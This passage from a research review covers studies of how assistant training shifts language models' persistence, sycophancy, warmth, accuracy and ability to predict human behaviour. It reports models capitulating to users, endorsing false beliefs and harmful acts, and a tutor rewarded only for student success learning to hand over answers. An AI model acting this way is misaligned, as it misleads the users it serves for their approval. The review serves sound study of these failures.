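These models already capitulated in fewer than one reply in ten, so the training had little to change. Penalising capitulation in Qwen3-8B left persistence at 0.52 and attunement at 0.53, neither of which differed significantly from parity.

The capitulation run also serves as a control, because Hunter and colleagues found that almost any extra training can shift a model's traits. This run used the same pool of good replies as the confrontation run and nearly as many pairs (499 against 527), but persistence didn't fall. General drift from extra training is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of persistence in Qwen3-8B.

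The results for the other two models are much less informative because those models capitulated so rarely that Chen and colleagues could assemble only 20 capitulation pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and 47 for Llama-3.1-8B. With three passes through the data in batches of 16, 20 pairs allow only a few updates. The judge called most comparisons ties, and persistence even fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B. These runs don't show whether training on many capitulation pairs would teach a model to persist.

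Chen and colleagues add that the rejected replies must come from the model itself. In a pilot that used only bad replies scripted by another model, Qwen3-8B learned to tell good replies from bad ones but hardly changed what it wrote. Elsewhere, however, they attribute the same pilot scores to training that was too short and too gentle. The later runs changed both the replies and the training settings, so either change could be the reason they worked.

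### Is the loss necessary?

A one-sentence prompt given to the untrained Qwen3-8B suggests that a model can avoid pushing without giving up too soon. The prompt asked the model to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. Attunement rose to 0.81, and the persistence win rate was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.53), which is not clearly different from an even 0.5.

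That interval includes parity, but it also includes the 0.40 that the model scored after training against confrontation, so we can't be sure that prompting reduced persistence less than the standard training did. The difference is clearer with the low-β run, which gained somewhat less attunement (0.73) than the prompt. Its persistence was 0.26, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.34, entirely below the prompt's. The prompt had an advantage, though, because it specified both qualities, while the training penalised only a lack of one.

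Chen and colleagues infer that optimising against confrontation causes the loss of persistence, but their imitation control complicates this. When they trained Qwen3-8B only to copy the good replies, with no rejected ones, persistence fell to 0.35, at least as large a drop as under preference optimisation, while attunement stayed at 0.52.

The model may have become less persistent because the good replies it was trained on were less persistent than its own. A reply needed only 2 out of 3 on persistence to count as rolling with resistance, and the good reply about the coffee ritual scored 2, while the model averaged 2.92 before this training. Copying such replies would lower persistence even without a penalty for pushing. Preference training on the same replies could have a similar effect wherever the rejected, confronting reply was more persistent. Repeating the experiment with only good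 replies that score 3 on both scales would help separate this explanation from a direct effect of the penalty.

### How far to trust the persistence score

Two AI judges at first disagreed often about persistence. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.33 on whether a reply kept the goal alive at all. It rose to 0.60 after the team required the judges to quote the words that did so. The two figures come from different sets of replies, which may account for some of the improvement.

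People agreed with each other much less. Three coders with two years of counselling training each scored 96 replies, and their average kappa was 0.13 for persistence and 0.42 for attunement. Most of the disagreement on persistence came from one coder, who gave high marks to assertive, agenda-pushing replies. The kappa between the other two was 0.65. The AI judge's kappa against the median of all three coders was 0.38.

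The human coders and the judge agreed more when they compared two replies directly, which is how the study produced its main results. On comparisons with a clear winner, the majority of coders chose the same reply as the judge 76% of the time for persistence and 71% for attunement, but they saw only 50 pairs. Chen and colleagues also relabelled the training data with a judge from a different model family and got nearly the same result, 0.41 for persistence and 0.58 for attunement.

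A harder problem is that the win rates may not separate persistence from pushiness. The instructions for scoring single replies distinguish the two, but when comparing replies, the judge is told only to choose the one that better keeps the session's goal alive, and might reasonably choose the pushier one. Some of the measured loss may therefore be the removal of pushing, which was the purpose of the training. More persistence is also not always better counselling. In sessions that experts had rated as poor, real counsellors averaged 1.95 for persistence, compared with 1.66 in good sessions, but only 0.49 for attunement, compared with 1.56.

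Chen and colleagues limit their claims to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one style of counselling and, for the main results, small training sets of roughly 500 to 1,000 pairs. In motivational interviewing the client has chosen the goal, so they don't assume that the trade-off carries over to conversations in which a system imposes it. They also judge one reply at a time, so a reply that looks like giving in could be a tactical concession that the counsellor makes up for later.

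The problem could also get worse in longer conversations. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes how counselling models commonly drift away from useful therapeutic work as a client resists, even though their replies still seem coherent. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested repeated objections and found that over ten turns models moved towards what the user wanted at that moment and away from the user's long-term goal.

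### Holding a position when the user disagrees

The counselling experiment began with models already trained as assistants. To see what changes when a base model is trained into an assistant, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, gave models a position to defend in a debate. The user then disagreed without giving an argument and asked for the model's thoughts. The table shows how often models that defended the position in their first reply still defended it in their second.

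| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 86% |

Chen and colleagues used two of these models, and both became far less persistent when trained into assistants. Pairs with 14 billion parameters or more showed almost no loss, or a gain. However, the base models may have had an advantage. They could converse only because the researchers put example dialogues in the prompt, and they tended to repeat the same output from the second turn on. This measure counts repetition as firmness, so the gap probably overstates the loss.

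As in the counselling study, a prompt restored much of the lost persistence. When Hong and colleagues told the assistants to reason as a third person called Andrew, the Qwen2.5-7B assistant held its position for an average of 4.0 of the five turns, up from 0.8, and Llama-3.1-8B for 4.6, up from 2.4. Evidently, both could defend a position for most of a conversation even though they didn't do so by default.

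Later studies followed open models through individual training stages, and the results depend on the training recipe. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds that assistants already give in to a bare challenge after imitation training. Preference optimisation then reduced this in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the habit mostly appeared before assistant training. In OLMo 3, for example, it rose after the developers introduced instruction-style text late in pretraining. Later training lowered the rate in the ordinary assistant and raised it in the reasoning version, by about 15 percentage points at most.

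The choice of preference data may explain some of this variation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference optimisation. The researchers also retrained Tülu 3 on pairs of replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. This version was more sycophantic than the original, whose developers had used GPT's judgements to choose the pairs. OLMo 3 may have become more likely to agree with a user's opinion but less likely to abandon an answer under pressure, since the two behaviours aren't quite the same.

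### Counsellors trained to make progress

Preference training can also keep a model on its goal. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied replies that comfort the user but fail to help. For example, someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first and get only reassurance. Raters mentally deleted every purely supportive sentence and checked whether the rest was still an adequate answer. When a scenario combined distress with a hard practical constraint, OLMo 2 failed this test 52.3% of the time after imitation training, but 13.8% after preference optimisation.

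In OLMo 2, the same kind of training was associated with fewer missed goals in one study and more giving in when users disagreed in the other. The difference may depend on what the user wants. The person who has lost a job is asking for practical help, so a reply that provides it should win more comparisons. A user who rejects an answer, or a client who defends their drinking, is asking the assistant to stop pushing. If people reward replies that satisfy the immediate request, training would make the model more persistent in the first case and less persistent in the second. This is a conjecture that neither study tested.

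Even with resistant clients, the effect of preference training depends on what the preferred replies have in common. In *ChatThero*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for addiction counselling with simulated patients, some of whom distrusted clinicians and struggled to resist their urges. GPT-4o ranked candidate replies on empathy, clinical relevance, safety and concreteness, so a merely soothing reply was unlikely to be preferred. With imitation training alone, patients' motivation reached 4 out of 5 after 48% of the conversation's turns. Adding preference optimisation reduced this to 26%, while empathy scores stayed about the same (4.90 and 4.93 out of 5).

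The result suggests that preference optimisation can make a counsellor more effective without making it colder. But the patients were language models, and GPT-4o both helped create the training data and scored motivation, so the counsellor may partly have learned to give responses that GPT-4o scores highly.

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) studied motivational interviewing itself, and chose preferred replies partly by simulating how the conversation would continue. Llama-2-7B improved modestly on both session satisfaction and working alliance, a measure of the relationship between counsellor and client. However, GPT-3.5 played both client and examiner, and neither score measures persistence separately.

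### Tutors who withhold the answer

A tutor has to persist in a different way, by getting the student to work through a problem even when giving the answer would be quicker. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a mathematics tutor for a simulated student. They used reinforcement learning to reward the tutor when the student could solve the problem afterwards, and to penalize it when AI judges found that it had given away the answer or taught badly.

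| Training | Conversations that gave away the solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| Imitation of good tutoring conversations | 36.0% | 8.9 points |
| Preference optimisation on whole conversations | 35.6% | 16.4 points |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty of 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
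| Reinforcement learning, penalty of 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Rewarding only the student's success taught the tutor to hand over the answer. With a penalty for doing so, the tutor gave away far fewer solutions than the original assistant and the student still improved more, so neither aim had to be sacrificed. Among the reinforcement-learning versions, however, the tutor that gave away the fewest solutions helped the student less than the one that gave away the most. Preference optimisation was less successful, although its training pairs favoured good tutoring. It used a fixed set of conversations, while reinforcement learning trained the tutor on its own conversations and their outcomes.

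The simulated student was there to learn, but real students sometimes press a tutor to agree with them. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a student stated a misconception, the tutor responded, and the student then pressed the tutor to agree, for example by citing class notes or asking not to be told they were wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of cases. The study didn't compare these models with earlier versions, so it can't show whether assistant training caused the lapses.

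It does show that an automatic judge can easily miss when a model politely gives in. As a judge, GPT-5.2 passed all 322 of its own replies that the final labels counted as lapses, and most of Claude's. A developer who used such a judge for the training reward could reward behaviour that a tutor needs to avoid.

Prompts may not be enough to keep a tutor firm either. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) concludes that instructions alone did not reliably make a tutor withhold answers under pressure. The tutor's designers had a separate part of the system, outside the model that writes the replies, decide what the tutor may reveal, and they added a fixed check on each turn.

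## Does a warmer tone make a model less direct and less accurate?

In principle, a model can become friendlier without changing the content of its answers. People often find it hard to be warm without softening bad news or telling white lies to protect a relationship. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether language models have a similar problem. Their study appeared in *Nature* and received a critical reply six months later.

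### Five models retrained to sound warmer

The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and accuracy. The new versions used informal language, expressed empathy and validated the user's feelings. The researchers then trained five finished assistants to imitate these replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

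The original and warm models then answered questions that have definite answers, covering trivia (the TriviaQA test), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The team asked each question in 18 ways. Some versions added a sentence expressing an emotion, a feeling about the model, or how much was at stake. Half also included a false belief, such as a user asking for the capital of France and adding that they think it's London. This produced more than 400,000 scored replies.

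One question was whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. An original model's answer was that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. Its warm version's answer was an invitation to explore this intriguing piece of history together, followed by the claim that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

GPT-4o graded the replies. It had to pass any reply that contained the correct answer somewhere, according to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). A reply that buried the right answer under reassurance would still count as correct, so the study tests accuracy but provides little evidence about directness.

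### How much accuracy fell

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and what was at stake | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
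| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages are lower than the increase of "between 10 and 30 percentage points" given in the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. In the preprint's detailed results, the increase was at least 10 points in only about a third of the combinations of model and message type. It ranged from 0.25 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-2.5-32B when a sad user stated a false belief.

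Even so, an average increase of 7 percentage points is large for models that started with error rates between 4% and 35%. On plain questions, error rates rose by about 60% relative to each task's starting rate.

The press release also says that warm models were around 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Warmth does seem to increase sycophancy, which means putting agreement ahead of accuracy. But sycophancy explains only part of the loss in accuracy. The gap in error rates rose from about 7 points to 11 when the user stated a false belief, so most of the gap was there even when the user hadn't stated one.

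The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. In this report's terms, the training seems to have changed the models' temperament more than their capability.

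### The version retrained to be cold

The warm models' extra errors might come from the drift that Hunter and colleagues found after almost any extra training. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on the cold versions. If extra training alone caused the errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

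They mostly didn't, with error rates ranging from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The team also instructed the original models to be warm, without retraining them. The table shows the share of correct answers for two models, as reported in the preprint.

| Model and message | Original | Trained to be warm | Trained to be cold | Instructed to be warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, question alone | 83% | 73% | 81% | 79% |
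| Qwen-2.5-32B, sadness and a false belief | 77% | 49% | 77% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, question alone | 78% | 74% | 85% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, sadness and a false belief | 72% | 62% | 76% | 68% |

When a sad user stated a false belief (second row), the warm Qwen model answered correctly about half the time, while the cold one did as well as the original. Both models learned from the same conversations with the same training settings, so the difference must come from how GPT-4o rewrote the replies.

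The cold version is still an imperfect control because its replies were also more direct, and directness might itself improve accuracy. Suppose retraining on these chats lowers a model's accuracy by five points and a direct style raises it by five. The cold model would then match the original, and retraining would look harmless when it wasn't. Ruling this out requires a third version, trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. The GPT-4o comparison has another weakness, because its cold training was unstable and the team used a lower learning rate, which changes a model less at each step.

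Instructing a model to be warm provides separate evidence, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The instruction lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy both on plain questions and when a sad user was wrong, though by less than training did. It made Llama-3.1-70B more accurate on plain questions but less accurate when a sad user was wrong. So at least in that model, warmth reduced accuracy mainly when the correct answer contradicted the user.

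### A reply that blames the training data

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, an October 2026 reply by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, focuses on the missing neutral version. They rebuilt the training set from the same public collection, sampling equally from six types of conversation, and made it about ten times larger. They argue that the original set may have been too small to train 8-billion-parameter models stably.

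They also found that, of 16,002 sampled conversations, 5,951 began with the assistant's turn instead of the user's and 132 contained only one speaker. They removed or repaired these because the two speakers are supposed to alternate in ordinary chat training. Ibrahim and colleagues drew on the same collection, so their sample may well have had similar faults. But their cold models trained on that same sample without losing accuracy, so malformed conversations alone can't explain why the warm models did worse than the cold ones.

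Shi and colleagues then trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original ChatGPT replies or warm rewrites of them. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before this training, after training on the original replies, and after training on the warm rewrites.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
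| Qwen3-8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

Accuracy fell in every case, whether the models were trained on warm or neutral replies. Averaged over the three tests, it fell by about 4, 6 and 9 points in the three models after neutral training, and by about 6, 6 and 5 points after warm training. Two of the models did slightly worse on trivia after warm training than after neutral training, but a 4-point difference on 500 questions could easily be chance. Only the warm replies had been rewritten, so if rewriting improved the text in other ways, it could have hidden some of the harm from warmth.

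Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training text and the test questions. ShareGPT conversations have many turns, while most test items are single short questions. To check this, they built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and again trained the models on warm replies. Accuracy on the same three tests then changed by −3 to +2 points.

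So warm training doesn't have to make a model much less accurate. But this second round also added less warmth. On a counselling test that scores empathy from 1 to 5, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 3.47 to 3.61, whereas training on the warm ShareGPT replies had raised it to 4.28. Accuracy may have fallen less simply because the model gained less warmth.

Shi and colleagues still found a drop on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. The models trained to be warm everywhere scored 9 to 23 points below their originals and 7 to 29 points below versions trained to match their tone to the task. However, the matched versions were also trained to correct users firmly, so their advantage may have come from that training rather than from the reduced warmth.

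Both of these experiments trained models by imitation. In a preliminary test of reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy and gave less weight to length and general quality. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK score from 26% to 20%. Its results on mathematics and common misconceptions didn't change. Reinforcement learning is closer than imitation to how developers reward polish, but this was a single run with no comparison model trained on a neutral reward.

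### Warmth only where it is wanted

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a model could be selectively warm. They gave two untrained assistants, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, different instructions about tone. The "selective empathy" instruction told the model to acknowledge feelings briefly when a topic was emotional, to answer factual questions plainly, and to correct wrong assumptions directly. In each cell below, GPT-4o-mini comes first and Llama-3.1-8B second.

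| Instruction | Empathy (1 to 5) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be direct and avoid emotional language | 3.67 / 3.47 | 82% / 74% | 73% / 66% | 76% / 55% |
| Make emotional connection the highest priority | 4.73 / 4.69 | 81% / 68% | 72% / 70% | 74% / 52% |
| Talk like the user's closest friend | 4.34 / 4.67 | 81% / 58% | 62% / 69% | 73% / 43% |
| Selective empathy | 3.35 / 3.64 | 83% / 80% | 75% / 70% | 76% / 62% |
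| Put accuracy first and warmth second | 3.79 / 3.78 | 85% / 80% | 73% / 68% | 77% / 59% |

The selective empathy instruction preserved accuracy in both models, and in Llama-3.1-8B it improved accuracy on all three tests. But GPT-4o-mini was less empathetic with it than with the plain instruction, even in counselling, where warmth was wanted. Shi and colleagues think the model applied the ban on "unnecessary warmth" too broadly. The instruction to put accuracy first worked a little better, since it made both models slightly warmer without reducing accuracy on these tests. Both instructions produced far lower empathy scores than the two very warm ones.

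The amount of empathy can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. The "closest friend" instruction, which uses wording from Ibrahim and colleagues, made Llama-3.1-8B about as empathetic as the instruction to put emotional connection first, but the model's score on common misconceptions fell by 16 points instead of 7. GPT-4o-mini was more empathetic under the emotional-connection instruction than under the friend instruction, yet it answered far more trivia questions correctly. Something else in the friend persona, perhaps its chattiness, seems to matter. Some of GPT-4o-mini's trivia loss may also be an artifact of the test, which required an exact match and could mark a friendly paraphrase as wrong.

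GPT-4o-mini came closest to combining a very warm tone with accuracy. When emotional connection was its highest priority, it lost only one or two points on these three tests, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 92% to 86%.

These results also partly support the study that Shi and colleagues criticise. The friend instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical questions by 12 points without any training, so distribution shift can't have caused that drop.

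### What survives of the first finding

Ibrahim and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to the reply by early December 2026. Some of their original claims hold up against it better than others.

The press release's claim that "warmth itself is the cause" now looks too strong. In three small models, training on ordinary ChatGPT replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Retraining on chat data could therefore have caused some of the 7-point average loss on plain questions, at least in the smaller models. The more careful claim in *Nature* is that warmth-related changes "probably" drive the loss, and that other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect.

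Shi and colleagues trained no cold models, so the gap between warm and cold training still stands. The finding about false beliefs also stands, because their tests didn't have users suggest wrong answers to factual questions. In their sycophancy test, users stated opinions on politics, philosophy or language research, and the model chose an answer from a list. Before any new training, the three models picked the user's view about 94% to 96% of the time, which left little room for warmth to make them more agreeable.

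The evidence that emotional prompts make warm models less accurate is now mixed. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions and tested two of the models trained on the smaller, test-like set. On trivia, medicine and misconceptions, the added emotion affected the warm versions about as little as the originals. The largest drop on any medical test was in an original model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 43% to 29% on medical reasoning, partly because it sometimes referred emotional users to crisis support instead of answering. But the experiment left out the models trained on warm ShareGPT replies, which most closely match those in the *Nature* study.

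The two studies suggest that warmth training can make a model more likely to confirm a user's mistake, especially when the user is sad, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the training data. It is much less clear that warmth makes a model worse at answering a plain question. Neither team trained the same model on warm, unchanged and cold replies. Doing so and then testing each version on questions that include false beliefs would resolve most of the disagreement.

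### Hedged advice

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model gives a straight answer when someone asks what to do, which accuracy tests don't measure. This is part of a broader test of social sycophancy, which the paper defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. A reply counts as indirect if it hedges or offers vague suggestions instead of clear guidance. In one example, a man asked if he was in the wrong for spending almost two months asking out a woman who kept dodging the question. A person told him bluntly that anything short of a yes is a no, while a Llama model offered a "neutral and empathetic perspective" and answered, "Not necessarily."

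On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models tested gave indirect replies 84% of the time, compared with 21% for people. They also validated the user's feelings 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people. The models differed widely. GPT-5 gave indirect replies about 53% of the time, and GPT-4o about 99%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

An LLM judge made these classifications, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. It is less certain that the categories capture faults. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy benchmark, objects that ELEPHANT's validation score flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Cold replies written to minimise ELEPHANT's scores passed its test, but most failed the *FIGS* measure of appropriate validation. The indirectness score has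 a similar weakness because hedging is sometimes right. For example, a three-sentence description of a marriage may not provide enough information for a firm verdict.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for a cause in the data developers use for preference optimisation. In advice conversations from three such datasets, 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. In a fourth dataset, which Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants, the figures were 47% and 41%. The preferred replies were also slightly more validating. These differences are small and may reflect something else that raters liked, but even a small difference could make a model more indirect if it is consistent across the data.

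The same method can also work in the opposite direction. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to be indirect only where people had been. On advice requests, its indirectness fell from 73 points above the human rate to 4 points below it. Its excess validation also fell, from 59 points to 6, although the training pairs had not been chosen to reduce it. In another copy, trained only against excess validation, excess indirectness fell from 73 points to 36.

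Training against either warmth or hedging reduced both, which is some of the most direct evidence that the two are linked, but it doesn't show why. The less validating replies in the training pairs may also have been more direct, so the model may have learned both differences from them. There was also no copy trained on neutral pairs, so the extra training itself could have caused some of the change.

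### Why a comparison with people isn't enough

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 AI systems and found that the systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the systems' average was 48 points higher.

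These rates cover only replies that clearly took a side. For the typical system, 885 of the 3,027 advice requests produced such a reply, so the study omits most of the noncommittal answers that ELEPHANT would count as indirect.

The team also tested the systems on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers included only posts where the forum had decided against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The systems sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above zero, but 51% is still high. The systems also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

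Neither this comparison nor ELEPHANT's can show that assistant training made models agreeable or indirect. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and they probably reflect American norms, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in the study's preprint. Reddit voters may also reward bluntness. A base model trained on a wider range of text might hedge and affirm more than these people do, even before assistant training. To isolate the effect of assistant training, researchers would have to give the same requests to a base model and to the assistant made from it.

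The *Science* study tested tone separately from content. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't, in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral one. Those who read an endorsement felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. Style had no significant effect on either outcome, so a neutral tone wouldn't protect users from an assistant that endorses whatever they have done.

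The experiments also suggest why training might favour endorsement. People discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of an assistant, and rated the endorsing version's replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If the people who rate replies for developers have similar tastes, preference optimisation would reward endorsement. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, so the size of that effect is unknown.

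## Does assistant training make a model worse at adapting to a partner or playing another role?

Tutors, negotiators and interviewers do better if they can anticipate the other person and adjust to what they learn. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that assistant training makes language models worse than their base models at predicting what people do. This could make them worse at adapting to people too. But predicting someone's choices, playing a person's part in a conversation and adapting to a partner are different abilities, and assistant training doesn't seem to affect them all in the same way.

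### Predicting people's choices

Binz and colleagues built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript records one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and how they answered. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it wasn't. The person in the published example correctly accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane", so a model has to expect some mistakes to predict this person well.

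The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each response the person actually made. Their measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$
\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid h_i)
$$

- y_i is the person's response number i, out of N responses.
- h_i is the transcript up to that point.
- p(y_i | h_i) is the probability that the model gave to that response.

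Lower values mean better predictions. A response that the model assigned a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum, and one assigned 20% adds 1.61. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% for a typical response.

The team compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families with their post-trained versions. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and averaged it over all the experiments. Predictions got worse by 0.11 after training to follow instructions, by 0.14 after training for step-by-step reasoning, and by 0.07 after training to process images. Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, so these effects are very small. They are also very consistent, since the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

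The gap has grown in newer Qwen models. It was 0.02 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The team reports this trend only for Qwen, so changes in one company's methods could explain it. The gap also varied by task, averaging 0.06 in economic games, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.18 in psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language), according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

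In experiments with a fixed set of options, the assistants' top guesses were right less often than the base model's, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain their poor scores. An unfamiliar format doesn't explain the gap either, because the assistants did even worse when the researchers put the transcripts into the assistants' usual chat format. The test may underrate the reasoning models, because they normally work through a problem before answering and had no chance to do so here.

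These results don't show that polish in particular is the cause. Reasoning training, which mainly rewards correct answers, had a larger average effect than instruction training. Binz and colleagues suggest that it overwrites the shortcuts and biases that shape human decisions. Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, a model trained on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, improved by a d of 0.28 on experiments it hadn't seen. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen more models trained on the same human choices, and cites Binz and colleagues' findings when explaining why the training started from base models.

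Telling a model about the person had almost no effect on its predictions. Binz and colleagues added a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and was negligible even in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to matter. Base models barely used this information either, so assistant training can't have removed much ability to use it.

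### One-off choices and repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that the effect on prediction can also be the opposite. They tested 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an assistant from the same developer. They gave each model the rules of a game and the conversation so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each choice, such as accepting an offer. The model whose probabilities correlated better with the human players' choices won the comparison. The counts below leave out pairs in which both models predicted poorly or either one assigned too little probability to the permitted answers.

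| What people were deciding | Base model predicted better | Assistant predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over how to divide money | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to trust a seller, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two-choice games played for 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models were much better at predicting repeated games, while assistants were better at predicting one-off choices. The same pattern held within the bargaining game, where assistants beat base models 61 to 32 at predicting the first round but lost 82 to 4 at predicting later rounds.

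Shapira and colleagues argue that assistant training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. In one-off games, people often do act roughly as they should in theory. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The assistants' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28. In later rounds of repeated games, people also retaliate and return favours, and raters are unlikely to reward an assistant for some of that behaviour.

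The assistants' success in predicting one-off choices shows that training hadn't damaged their predictions in general. Shapira and colleagues also say that training left the relevant knowledge intact, but their own prompts give little support for this. They tried ten wordings on bargaining and negotiation, including a direct request to predict what a human would do and instructions to imagine a selfish or emotional player. The base models still won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. In Hong and colleagues' debates, by contrast, a prompt restored much of the firmness that the assistants lacked.

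The two studies disagree about gambles. Binz and colleagues found worse predictions in every area they tested, including risky choices. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Psych-201 transcripts include each person's earlier answers, which makes a session of gambles more like a repeated game. The likelihood measure also penalises overconfidence, which a correlation can miss.

### Assistants in the user's role

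Developers often test an assistant by having another language model play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people. That model is usually an assistant too. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared assistants playing users with UserLM-8b, a model they had trained specifically for that role. They started from a Llama 3 base model and used about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. UserLM-8b learned to write the user's next message rather than the assistant's, given the conversation so far and a general description of what the user wanted. It also learned when to end the conversation.

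| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | Llama-3-8B assistant playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
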